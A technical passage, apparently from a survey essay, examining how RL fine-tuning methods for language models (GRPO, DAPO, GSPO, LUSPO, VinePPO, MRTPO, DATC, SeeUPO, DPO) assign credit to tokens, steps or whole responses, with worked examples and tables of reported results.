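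Clipping treats tokens within the same response differently. Trainers often split a batch of responses into smaller batches and update the model after each one, so the later updates use responses from a slightly older model. PPO and GRPO correct for this with a ratio for each token, its current probability divided by its probability under the older model, and they set limits on that ratio, for example 0.8 and 1.2. If a token in a successful response has gone from a probability of 0.10 to 0.13, its ratio is 1.3, which is above the limit, so its gradient becomes zero. In an unsuccessful response, a token's gradient becomes zero when its ratio drops below 0.8.

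Limiting the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one keeps the model from moving too far on old data, but tokens that began with the same advantage no longer all contribute to the update. An upper limit of 1.2 allows a token's probability to rise from 0.50 to 0.60, but a rare token's only from 0.010 to 0.012. Lambert points out that the rare tokens may be key reasoning steps. An alternative called CISPO also limits the ratio but lets every token keep a gradient.

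### The unit hidden in an average

The exact policy gradient sums over the tokens of a response without dividing by their number. In practice, programmers average the token losses, and how they average determines how much a long response counts, for example in a batch with one response of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, both with an advantage of 1.

| Method | Weight per token, short response | Weight per token, long response | Total, short | Total, long |
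|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DAPO | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Suppose one response has 100 tokens and another has 1,000. GRPO gives the two responses equal weight, so a token in the short one counts ten times as much as a token in the long one. DAPO gives all 1,100 tokens equal weight. Dr. GRPO divides the sum of the token losses by the number of responses and by a constant, which is typically the maximum response length and is 1,000 here.

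DAPO and Dr. GRPO give the two responses the same relative weights, but only DAPO's weight per token depends on how many tokens the batch contains. If the long response had only 100 tokens, DAPO's weight per token would rise to 0.005, while Dr. GRPO's would stay at 0.0005. Dr. GRPO therefore matches the exact policy gradient up to a constant factor.

GRPO averages the loss over a response's tokens, which has the same effect as dividing the advantage by the response's length. Suppose a 100-token method and a 1,000-token method both lead to correct answers with an advantage of 0.25. The token that begins the short method then gets a credit of 0.25/100 = 0.0025, while the token that begins the long one gets 0.00025. GRPO thus pushes the model towards the short method although both work equally well. For wrong answers the effect reverses, since each token is penalized less in a long answer than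 in a short one.

Dividing by length can also be justified, because long responses have noisier gradients. He et al. compared the methods, assuming that variance is proportional to length and that responses are independent. By their formula, the noise relative to the average gradient for the two responses in the table is about 1.7 times as large with DAPO and Dr. GRPO as with GRPO.

VL Norm weights responses by a power of their length, then rescales the weights so that their sum stays constant. With VL Norm added to DAPO, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 86.6% accuracy on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, in 375 steps, while DAPO alone took 1,000. After 1,000 steps, the model trained with VL Norm was 4.6 percentage points more accurate than the one trained with DAPO alone.

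He and colleagues describe VL Norm as unbiased, but this depends on the questionable assumption that short and long responses have the same gradient on average, so that length affects only the noise. If short answers to a problem are more often correct, or use different methods, changing their weight also changes the direction of the update. In its minimum-variance form, VL Norm uses the same relative weights as GRPO within a group, so it also favors short correct answers, as GRPO does.

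*EviRover* (2026) criticises averaging over all tokens in AI agent training, where a few responses can be extremely long. Suppose the short response in the table is correct and the long one is wrong, with advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. GRPO gives them total weights of +0.25 and −0.25, which balance. DAPO gives them about +0.05 and −0.45, so the update mostly makes the wrong response's tokens less likely. The batch then contains the equivalent of 1.2 responses instead of 2, by the common measure of one divided by the sum of the squared shares.

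The exact policy gradient has the same imbalance, since it also gives each token equal weight. The objection is therefore about noise and stability in small batches, and it does not show that averaging over tokens optimizes the wrong objective. Lambert concludes that the best choice depends on the setup. He also warns that adding up gradients from several smaller batches can reverse the balance between long and short responses.

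### The case for one ratio per response

At the first update on a batch, the current and old models are the same, so every ratio is 1. GRPO and GSPO then make identical updates, since both give each token the response's advantage divided by the response's length. They differ only in how they correct later updates for the change in the model.

The correction, called importance sampling, estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another. It weights each sample by its probability under the first distribution divided by its probability under the second. Zheng and colleagues object that GRPO does this with only one sampled token at each position, although the method relies on averaging over many samples. They argue that the ratios therefore add noise, which accumulates over long responses, and that clipping makes it worse. They report that models trained with GRPO sometimes collapsed,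 and that going back to an earlier checkpoint and adjusting the settings did not help.

"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" (GSPO) argues that the ratio and the clipping should apply to the whole response because the reward does. But the exact ratio for a response is a product of many token ratios and can vary widely, so GSPO uses the geometric mean, the nth root of that product for n tokens. For the earlier example of two tokens with ratios of 1.2 and 0.9, the possible corrections are as follows.

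| Correction | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Separate token ratios (GRPO, DAPO) | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| Exact ratio of the response | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Root of the exact ratio (GSPO) | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Product of the ratios so far | 1.20 | 1.08 |

The last row is the proposal in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) to give each token the product of all ratios up to and including its own. According to the paper, separate token ratios are biased but have little noise, while the exact ratio is unbiased but very noisy. Taking the root, as GSPO does, reduces the noise but brings back a bias. GSPO's correction therefore applies to the whole response, as the reward does, but differs from the exact importance sampling correction.

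GSPO also clips whole responses, while GRPO clips single tokens. The root is close to 1 for long responses, so Zheng and colleagues set the limits at 0.9997 and 1.0004, compared with 0.8 and 1.27 for GRPO. Suppose the probability of one token in a successful 1,000-token response rises by half while the others stay the same. That token's ratio of 1.5 is above GRPO's limit, so GRPO ignores it and trains on the other 999. In GSPO, the response's ratio is 1.5^(1/1000), or about 1.0004, which is just over the limit, so all 1,000 tokens lose their gradient.

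The same change would not trigger clipping in an unsuccessful response. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) derives the general rule that a sharp rise in the probability of a few tokens can remove a response with a positive advantage from the update, but increases the weight of a response with a negative advantage.

### The evidence for GSPO

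Zheng and colleagues compared GSPO with GRPO on a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, making four updates per batch. In their curves, GSPO reached higher training rewards and better results in competition maths and programming for the same amount of computation. GSPO learned faster even though it clipped about 100 times as many tokens as GRPO. They take this as a sign that GRPO's token gradients are noisy.

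The model is a mixture of experts, meaning each token passes through only some parts of the network, called experts. After a single update, about 10% of the experts used for the same response had changed, so its token probabilities could jump. To train properly, GRPO needed a workaround called Routing Replay, which makes the current model use the same experts as the old one. GSPO did not need it, presumably because large changes in single-token probabilities average out over a response. The team also used GSPO for the released Qwen3 models.

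This is good evidence that GSPO is useful for this kind of model, but weaker evidence that the units should match, because the comparison changed the ratio, the unit of clipping and the clipping limits all at once. The results are training curves for one model, without a table of final scores.

A method can treat the whole response as the unit in one step and the token as the unit in another. *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* (Glazyrina, Kryzhanovskiy and Ischenko, 2026) describes an earlier method, GMPO, that takes the geometric mean over the response but clips each token separately. The paper's own method also uses the geometric mean, and gradually reduces a token's weight as its ratio moves away from 1. The paper reports better stability and results in maths and coding, but it limited responses to 512 tokens, far shorter than those of current reasoning models. GSPO also has a variant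 that allows each token its own advantage but still uses the ratio for the whole response.

Later work by the GSPO team also weakens the case against token ratios. In experiments with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, Zheng and colleagues found that the basic policy gradient with token-level corrections was the most stable method when they made one update per batch. With several updates, they needed both clipping and Routing Replay to keep training stable.

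They trace the remaining mismatch to two causes. The model changes between updates, and the software that generates text computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. Large differences of these kinds seem more likely than the token-level objective itself to have caused the instability that motivated GSPO.

### Length effects in GSPO

GSPO takes the nth root of the probability ratio for a response of n tokens. Its clipping limits therefore apply to an average per token, which keeps the ratios of long and short responses on a similar scale. But differentiating the root puts a factor of 1/n in front of the token gradients, so GSPO has the same preference for short correct answers as GRPO. Lambert's summary that GSPO divides by length to prevent length bias is true of the clipping but not of the gradient.

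Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that this length preference has a larger effect in GSPO than in GRPO. In GRPO, the pressure from correct answers to be short roughly balances the pressure from wrong answers to be long. GSPO clips far more, and trainers often set a tighter limit for wrong responses than for correct ones. Clipping therefore removes a larger share of the wrong responses, which leaves a net pressure towards short answers.

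When the team, from the Chinese company Meituan, trained a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, its responses became steadily shorter with GSPO and longer with GRPO. After the team added harder maths problems to the training data, responses became longer with GSPO as well.

Their fix, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the factor of 1/n.

| Model and measure | GSPO | LUSPO |
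|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, average of four maths tests | 37.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, average length in tokens | 2,611 | 3,940 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 76.7% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 59.2% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, average length in tokens | 6,757 | 11,014 |

The models improved, but they also wrote 50% to 60% more, so the gains could come from the additional reasoning. Showing that the tokens received better credit would require a comparison at equal length. Liu and colleagues also used clipping limits more than six times as far from 1 as those in the GSPO paper, so GSPO may not have performed at its best in their runs.

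On six tests with images, LUSPO had the highest average (45.6%, against 44.0% for GRPO and 43.6% for GSPO), but GRPO beat it on two. For one of these two, DynaMath, the paper lists a gain of 0.7 points over GSPO, but its scores of 24.6% for LUSPO and 25.9% for GSPO show a loss of 1.3 points.

Even after the loss is multiplied by length, GSPO's ratio is still a root of the exact ratio, so two responses with different exact ratios can get the same GSPO ratio. Suppose the token ratios in two responses have an average logarithm of 0.001. GSPO gives both responses a ratio of 1.001. If one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, their exact ratios are e^0.1 ≈ 1.11 and e^1 ≈ 2.72. *VESPO* (2026) and *ReSPO* (2026) both make this criticism.

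The clipping limits have the same problem. An upper limit of 1.0004 lets a 100-token response become about 4% more likely, a 1,000-token response about 49% more likely, and a 10,000-token response about 55 times as likely. A single per-token limit is therefore much looser for long responses, even though the GSPO team justified the method by treating the response as the unit.

*VESPO* and *ReSPO* instead apply a fixed function to the exact ratio for the whole response, which limits extreme values without dividing by length. Two responses with the same average log ratio per token but different lengths can then get different weights. *ReSPO* acknowledges that this approach also introduces some bias to reduce noise.

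## Does finer credit train better models?

Perfect credit for every token would give the same average update as uniform credit but with less noise, so the model would need fewer responses to learn the same thing.

Suppose a model makes a sign error early in a solution, then a second error that cancels it, and reaches the right answer. GRPO reinforces both errors as strongly as the correct steps, and only the penalties from other, failed responses undo this. A trainer who knew that the sign error had lowered the chance of success could penalize it after one response. The problem is worse for agents, which act over many turns. Zhang points out that uniform credit penalizes one wrong tool call in the third turn as much as dozens of correct actions after it. In one programming setup that the survey describes, agents averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

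The main argument against finer credit is that nobody observes it, so trainers have to estimate it. Random errors in the estimates average out, but a systematic error keeps pushing the model the wrong way, even with more data. Estimating credit also takes extra computation.

### Learned value networks

PPO's value network usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, with an output layer that produces a single number, the predicted reward. Training reduces the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that responses receive.

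The simplest estimate of a token's advantage is the prediction after the token minus the prediction before it. In the two-token example, an accurate network predicts 0.5 at the start and 0.8 after *a*, so *a* gets +0.3 whether or not the response succeeds. But if the network wrongly predicts 0.4 after *a*, then *a* gets −0.1 every time, and the model learns to avoid the better token. Replacing the second prediction with the actual reward prevents this. The noise returns, but *a* gets the correct +0.3 on average.

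PPO can mix the two with a setting λ between 0 and 1. Let δₜ be the change in prediction at token t, or, for the last token, the reward minus the last prediction. Leaving out the KL penalty, the advantage is

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, a token's credit is just the change in the prediction at that token. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, so the credit is the final reward minus the prediction before the token. Lowering λ reduces noise but makes the credit depend more on the network's predictions.

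Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, tested how accurate the value network's predictions are. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B with PPO on MATH, a set of competition problems. They estimated the true value of a prefix by sampling 256 continuations from it and computing the fraction with correct answers, which is accurate to about 0.03. Early in training, few of the network's predictions were within 0.05 of this estimate, but the share later rose to about 65%. The researchers also sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix. For most of training, the network gave the best step the highest value about as often as random guessing would.

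The network looked well trained by the usual measure, since its predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variance in rewards. I suspect a network can explain most of that variance by telling easy problems from hard ones. Credit depends on differences between steps within one solution, which are much smaller than the differences between problems. The network's errors also grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that it had memorised typical openings and could not generalise to the more varied text that followed.

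### Sampling continuations from a prefix

A trainer can estimate values without a second network because it can restart the model from any prefix. Kazemnejad and colleagues divide each response into reasoning steps. The current model writes nine continuations from the prefix before each step, and the share that reach the correct answer is that prefix's estimated value. A step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it, and every token in the step gets that advantage. The model does not train on the continuations.

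If three of the nine continuations sampled from just before a step succeed, and eight of the nine sampled from just after it do, the step's estimated advantage is 0.89 − 0.33 = +0.56. If a step leaves the chance of success unchanged at 50%, its estimated advantage averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.24, about half the noise of uniform credit. A response with ten steps needs 90 continuations, although those that start late in the response are short.

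These estimates were within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time, which is surprisingly good for nine samples. When the true value is 0.5, the closest possible estimates are 4/9 and 5/9, and both miss by more than 0.05. Most of the accurate estimates therefore probably come from prefixes where success or failure was already almost certain. This agrees with the team's finding that most steps hardly change the chance of success.

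The team trained two models on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO in all four combinations of model and dataset, with a wider gap on MATH. The table shows how long VinePPO took to match PPO's best accuracy on the same hardware.

| Model | Time per update, compared with PPO | Updates needed | Total time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
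| RhoMath 1.1B | up to 5 times as long | one ninth | one third |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | up to 2 times as long | about one third | about two thirds |

VinePPO also needs no value network, which saves 112 GB of memory for a 7-billion-parameter model. In tests with one, three and nine continuations per prefix, more continuations gave higher accuracy.

PPO and VinePPO used the same settings, which the team had tuned for PPO, and differed only in how they estimated values. VinePPO did better, even though it gives one advantage to a whole step while PPO gives each token its own. The comparison therefore supports more accurate credit, but not smaller units. GRPO and RLOO use a coarser unit than VinePPO, but the team tuned them separately. All methods trained on 64 responses per question, and VinePPO generated its continuations in addition to these.

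Sampling continuations is also inexact. Zhang cites evidence that feeding a prefix back into the model does not fully restore the state in which the model first wrote it, and recommends repeating identical branches to measure the resulting noise. For agents, the trainer would also have to restore anything the agent has changed outside the model, such as a database.

### Redistributing a response's score

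An approach that takes less compute keeps the response's advantage but weights it differently for each token. Perfect token advantages would change only the noise in the update, but these weights generally change the average update too, so experiments are needed to tell whether they help.

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to training with several rewards at once. For example, a model that writes SQL database queries gets one reward for using the right format, one if the query runs and one if it returns the right result. An earlier method, GDPO, computes a separate advantage for each reward, adds them up and gives every token the sum. The new method, MRTPO, uses the same advantages but places each one mainly on the tokens relevant to its reward.

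To find these tokens, the model rereads its own response twice for each reward. One version of the prompt includes what the automatic checker knows, such as the error message or the correct query, and the other omits it. The more the next-token probabilities differ at a position, the more relevant the token. Its weight is

w = 0.5 + 0.5 × (difference at this token / average difference in the response)

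so a token with no difference gets 0.5 and one with five times the average gets 3. Suppose a response has an advantage of +1 for format and −0.5 for its result, because the query selects the wrong column. GDPO gives every token +0.5, including the wrong column. If the column has a weight of 0.5 for format and 3 for the result, MRTPO gives it 0.5 × 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −1, before a final rescaling and a cap on large values.

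The table shows average accuracy in percent and the standard deviation across training runs. The tool-calling figures are for tests based on real user requests.

| Task and model size | GDPO | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|
| SQL, 3 billion parameters | 67.3 ± 1.7 | 68.6 ± 0.2 |
| SQL, 7 billion | 71.6 ± 0.3 | 73.2 ± 0.2 |
| Following instructions, 4 billion | 61.4 ± 0.8 | 62.5 ± 0.3 |
| Following instructions, 7 billion | 56.7 ± 0.8 | 57.4 ± 0.6 |
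| Tool calling, 1.5 billion | 67.1 ± 2.4 | 68.7 ± 0.9 |
| Tool calling, 3 billion | 68.9 ± 0.4 | 69.6 ± 0.7 |

The gains are consistent but small, and several are no larger than the variation between runs. The clearest benefit was learning in fewer updates. After ten updates on tool calling, the smaller model used the required format in 97% of test cases with MRTPO and in 2% with GDPO. Each MRTPO update took 10% to 20% longer.

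Zhai and colleagues argue that the benefit grows with the number of rewards. They cite instruction following, which had the most rewards and improved by 2.4 and 3.2 points on one test, IFBench. On the averages in the table, however, instruction following improved less than SQL did.

The two methods differed only in where they placed credit, but MRTPO used the correct query to decide where, while GDPO used it only to score the result. When the team shuffled the weights within each response, the 7-billion-parameter model's SQL accuracy fell to 71.0%, slightly below GDPO's, which shows that the positions mattered.

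*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* describes DATC, a method for RLHF. The reward model's gradient shows the direction in which a small change to the text at each position would raise the score. DATC compares this direction with the change GRPO is about to make there. If the response has a positive advantage, DATC gives more weight to tokens where a higher probability should raise the score. If the advantage is negative, it gives more weight to tokens where a lower probability should raise the score.

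Let d be the predicted benefit of making a token more likely. Each token's weight is proportional to e^(A·d/τ), where A is the advantage of the response and τ controls how uneven the weights are. The weights average 1. With A = 1 and τ = 1, three tokens with benefits of 1, 0 and −1 get weights of 2.00, 0.73 and 0.27. With A = −1, the order reverses. The main experiments cap the weights at 4.

DATC and GRPO shared all other settings, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of how credit is divided among tokens. DATC scored higher in all four comparisons and took 5.7% to 9.1% more GPU time. The largest gain was for Qwen3-14B-Base, where the researchers also tried other ways of dividing credit. The scores are win rates, in percent, on two tests of open-ended instructions.

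| Division of credit | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (GRPO) | 37.4 | 28.5 |
| DATC | 49.6 | 39.3 |
| DATC weights in shuffled positions | 32.6 | 27.0 |
| DATC without the direction | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| P2T (estimated effect of replacing each token) | 36.4 | 29.7 |
| RED (change in reward-model score at each token) | 13.2 | 22.3 |

The version without the direction uses only the sizes of the two gradients, so it shows where a change would matter but not whether the planned change would help. Training with it left the model's AlpacaEval score below the 7.0% it had achieved before reinforcement learning. For the instruction-tuned version of the same model, DATC's gain on AlpacaEval was only 0.9 points, less than the variation between its three runs.

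Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, suggest why fine credit can do harm. When people judge only whole responses, the reward model's score is noisy and contains little information about single tokens. Dividing it very finely can amplify that noise and pass on the reward model's quirks. Because people tend to judge meaningful units such as claims, the team instead divides the score among sentences first, then makes limited adjustments within each sentence. RED's result fits this argument, but DATC's shows that a score for the whole response can still support useful token weights.

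### Treating the whole response as one action

In early 2024, PPO was the standard algorithm for RLHF. *Back to Basics*, a paper by Cohere researchers, argued that PPO's token-level components were unnecessary when only complete responses receive rewards. The researchers expected noise to matter less than in other reinforcement learning, because a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens.

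They compared four methods on summarising Reddit posts and on helpful and harmless dialogue. REINFORCE and RLOO treat the response as one action. PPO and a simpler method, vanilla policy gradient, treat each token as an action and use a learned baseline for each prefix. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's response to a reference response.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
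|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

RLOO beat PPO by up to 32 points, but this lead can't be attributed to the unit of credit alone, because RLOO also uses a different baseline and several responses per prompt. PPO may also have had poor settings. On dialogue, the Llama model trained with PPO wrote responses averaging only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for the one trained with RLOO.

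REINFORCE and vanilla policy gradient are more alike, and they score similarly. Both update every token. Vanilla policy gradient uses a different baseline and leaves out KL penalties from earlier tokens, but neither difference should change the average update much. The theory therefore predicts similar scores, and finding them does not show that accurate token credit would be useless.

A separate experiment with λ is more informative because it varied only how much PPO relied on its value network. Reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell with each lower value tested (0.95, 0.5 and 0). At least in this setting, the value network's errors hurt training more than its noise reduction helped.

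Methods without a value network, especially GRPO, later became common in training for reasoning. The VinePPO results suggest another explanation for the Cohere findings, because a token-level method with poor estimates can do worse than uniform credit even if good estimates would do better. The responses in the Cohere experiments were also very short by current standards, so they contained less irrelevant text to add noise.

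### Treating a whole turn as one action

In a task with several turns, the environment responds between the model's turns. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SeeUPO* that each turn should count as one action in such tasks.

Their objection to GRPO concerns its baseline. Suppose half of all attempts at a task succeed, but one attempt has reached a point where success is 90% likely. GRPO still subtracts the group average of 0.5, so even an ordinary next action gets an average credit of +0.4. This surplus normally cancels out, but it doesn't when clipping removes the gradient for some actions and keeps it for others. The problem disappears if the whole task consists of a single response treated as one action, because the only decision is at the start.

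For tasks with several turns, Hu and colleagues update the last turn first and work backwards. After each update, they multiply the attempt's advantage by the ratio of that turn's new probability to its old one. If the advantage is +0.5 and the last turn has become 1.2 times as likely, the turn before it gets an advantage of +0.6. An earlier turn's credit thus depends on how well the improved later turns would follow it.

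The team proves that this procedure converges to the best policy under idealised conditions. The proof treats each turn as a separate agent with its own policy. In practice, one network generates every turn, so updating the policy for an early turn also changes it for later turns, and it is unclear how much of the guarantee still holds.

The experiments used AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, and the multi-turn part of BFCL v4, a test of tool use. The figures are percent success rates, averaged over both.

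| Method | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 42.8 | 39.4 |
| GRPO | 40.9 | 42.4 |
| GSPO | 37.4 | 39.3 |
| SeeUPO | 53.1 | 60.8 |

SeeUPO also trained steadily, while GRPO and GSPO collapsed in one of the four combinations of model and test. But besides changing the unit of credit, SeeUPO updates the turns in a different order and scales advantages differently, and the team found in its own tests that the order affects the results. All methods used clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2. These are hundreds of times as far from 1 as the limits GSPO's developers chose, so GSPO was probably a weak baseline.

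A turn is larger than a token but smaller than a complete attempt. SeeUPO can give different credit to different turns of the same attempt, which GRPO cannot do. The results are therefore as much an argument for finer credit as against it.

### When has finer credit helped?

The successful methods all used information about individual parts of a response beyond its total score. VinePPO got this information from new continuations, MRTPO from the checker's reference answers and error messages, and DATC from the reward model's gradient. PPO's value network estimated credit from final rewards alone. I think having this extra information matters more than whether the unit of credit is a token, a step or a turn.

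The information also has to be matched to the right positions, since shuffling the weights removed the benefit in both experiments where this was tested. Uniform credit is a sensible default when such information is unavailable, especially for short responses with a single score. For long solutions, VinePPO's sampling can be worth the extra compute if the model can restart from a prefix and a program can check the answer quickly.

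None of these experiments used a model with more than 14 billion parameters. DATC helped much less when Qwen3-14B had already been tuned to follow instructions, so the large gains on base models may not carry over to stronger starting models.

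## Does direct preference optimization learn about tokens or whole responses?

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, trains a model on a fixed collection of prompts, each with two responses and a label for the one people preferred. The responses have no individual scores, and the model generates nothing during training. Some researchers argue that DPO assigns credit to single tokens as a by-product, even though each label only compares two whole responses.

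### From a preference to a loss

The derivation, which Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, set out in a few lines, begins with the RLHF objective: the average reward r(x, y) minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The model that maximizes this objective has a known form:

p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. With β = 1, the factor for a response with a reward of 1 is e ≈ 2.72 times the factor for a response with a reward of 0. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, but nobody can compute it because it is a sum over every possible response to the prompt.

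Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log[p*(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

DPO combines this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn scores into choices. In that model, people prefer response y_w to response y_l with probability σ(r_w − r_l), where σ is the sigmoid from earlier. If the rewards differ by 1, for example, people pick the better response 73% of the time. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the term β · log Z(x), and it drops out of the difference. Training the model to predict the labels then gives the DPO loss for one pair:

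L = −log σ(u), with u = β · [log-ratio of y_w − log-ratio of y_l]

By the chain rule, each response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. The loss depends on the responses only through these two sums. Suppose the preferred response has three tokens with log-ratios of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the rejected one has two tokens with log-ratios of −0.3 and −0.7. The sums are 1 and −1, so with β = 0.1, u is 0.2 and the loss is 0.60. If the three tokens had log-ratios of 0, 0 and 1 instead, the loss would be the same.

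The gradient has the same structure. Writing g for a token's gradient, as before, it is

∇L = −β · σ(−u) · [sum of g over y_w − sum of g over y_l]

In the example, the factor in front is 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045. The update pushes every token of the preferred response up with that weight and every token of the rejected response down with the same weight. GRPO also gives every token in a response the same credit, but it uses a group of responses instead of a pair.

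The exception is any opening that the two responses share. Its tokens have the same prefixes and the same gradients in both responses, so their contributions cancel exactly. If a pair differs only from the tenth token onwards, the first nine tokens contribute nothing to the update, but the pair still cannot assign separate credit to each of the later tokens.

### The token-level reading

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived the same loss in a different way. They treated each token as an action and asked what the best model's token probabilities would look like. The answer uses a quantity called the soft value of a prefix s:

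V(s) = β · log(average of e^(R/β))

Here R is the reward still to come, and the average is over the reference model's continuations from s. An ordinary average of R would measure how well the reference model does from s. The soft value is usually higher because it is the best trade-off between reward and KL penalty that any model could reach from s. It is zero at the end of a response.

If s′ is the prefix after adding token v to s, the best model satisfies

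β · log[p*(v | s) / p_ref(v | s)] = r(s, v) + V(s′) − V(s)

A token's scaled log-ratio equals its own reward plus the change in soft value it causes, which closely resembles an advantage. A token that earns no reward itself can still become more likely if it leads to a state with higher soft value.

Adding up the equation over a whole response makes the intermediate soft values cancel. The value after the first token appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later one, which leaves

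β · (sum of the token log-ratios) = total reward − V(prompt)

Mathematicians call this telescoping. V(prompt) equals β · log Z(x), and it likewise cancels out of the loss because it is the same for both responses in a pair.

### The two-token example again

In the earlier example, a made success more likely than b did, c and d made no difference, and chance determined the rest. We can let the model influence the rest too by adding a third token, the final answer, which the reference model gets right with probability 0.8 after a and 0.2 after b. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 1.

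If p is the reference model's chance of success from a prefix, the soft value is log(p · e + 1 − p), or

V = log(1 + p(e − 1))

At the start, p is 0.5 and V is 0.620. After a, V is 0.865, and after b it is 0.295. Adding c or d changes neither p nor V. The log-ratio formula then gives the best model's probabilities.

| Token | Log-ratio | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.865 − 0.620 = +0.245 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
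| b | 0.295 − 0.620 = −0.325 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| c or d | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| right answer after a | 1 − 0.865 = +0.135 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| wrong answer after a | 0 − 0.865 = −0.865 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| right answer after b | 1 − 0.295 = +0.705 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| wrong answer after b | 0 − 0.295 = −0.295 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Every response with a right answer totals +0.38, however it began, and every response with a wrong answer totals −0.62. The success rate rises from 50% to 73%.

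Although the reward depended only on the final answer and nobody judged the first token, a gains, b loses and c stays the same, which is what most people wanted when the example first came up. A reward for whole responses can therefore imply credit for single tokens, provided the model fits that reward across all possible responses.

The implied credit also depends on what the model could do later. With β = 0.1, which penalizes drifting from the reference model less, the best model gives a right answer almost every time from either branch. The probability of a then settles at 0.80 rather than approaching 1, because choosing b barely lowers the chance of a right answer.

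### What the optimum leaves open

The log-ratio combines a token's own reward with the change in soft value, and the two can't be separated using the model alone. If we assign any number Φ(s) to each prefix s and add Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of the token that leads from s to s′, the intermediate terms cancel when we sum over a response. Its total reward therefore stays the same as long as Φ is zero at the start and at the end. The table shows three ways of rewarding the response "a, c, right answer".

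| Scheme | a | c | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at the end | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Some credit for the good opening | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| A large bonus for c, taken back at the next token | 0 | 5 | −4 |

All three schemes lead to the same preferences and the same best model if trainers apply each one consistently to all responses. In that model, c has a log-ratio of zero. No comparison of whole responses could rule out the last scheme, even though it is absurd as an account of what c contributes. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge this, and they use the equivalence, a known result about reward shaping, to prove that DPO can represent the preferences produced by any token reward.

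Rafailov and colleagues also show that any language model is the best model for some token reward, which makes the theory less informative than it first seems. Even if a model is badly trained or has random parameters, one can read its log-ratios as token-level credit for some reward. Whether that reward is related to human preferences depends on the training data, as they acknowledge.

Preference data do little to determine how each token's probability should change. If a trainer knew the preference probabilities for every possible pair of responses, the sums would fix the probability of every response and therefore of every token. Real datasets usually have only two responses to a prompt. Suppose the only label is a preference for "a, c, right answer" over "b, c, wrong answer". One model could raise the probability of a from 0.50 to 0.73 and leave the later tokens unchanged. Another could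 leave a unchanged and move the probability of c to 0.73 after a and 0.27 after b. Both models have u = 1 and the same loss, although the second gives all the credit to a token that does not matter.

In practice, training would change the probability of every token somewhat, since each step pushes all the tokens of a response with equal weight. Here c gets pushed up after a and down after b, and these pushes may partly cancel because they act on the same parameters. Other pairs may correct the rest. In GRPO, such errors cancel as the model generates more responses. DPO has a fixed dataset, so correcting any errors that don't cancel there depends on how the network generalizes.

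### Evidence from summaries and search

Rafailov and colleagues looked for token-level credit in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model they had trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. In their main example, a user who had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 dollars was offered 38,000 for an entry-level position. The researchers changed a correct summary so that the offer was 250,000 and the position was in management, then scored each token by its scaled log-ratio. The wrong salary and the wrong position got low scores, while the scores of the surrounding words hardly changed. The second error got a low score even though the text before it was already wrong.

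This is encouraging, but the demonstration covers only a few summaries, and the researchers call for larger studies. The scores could also arise because DPO generally makes a model more confident. Tokens that were already unlikely after their prefix would then become even less likely, and 250,000 is an unlikely salary in this context. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare the scores with the results of sampled continuations, as the VinePPO researchers did for PPO's value network, or at least include surprising tokens that are correct.

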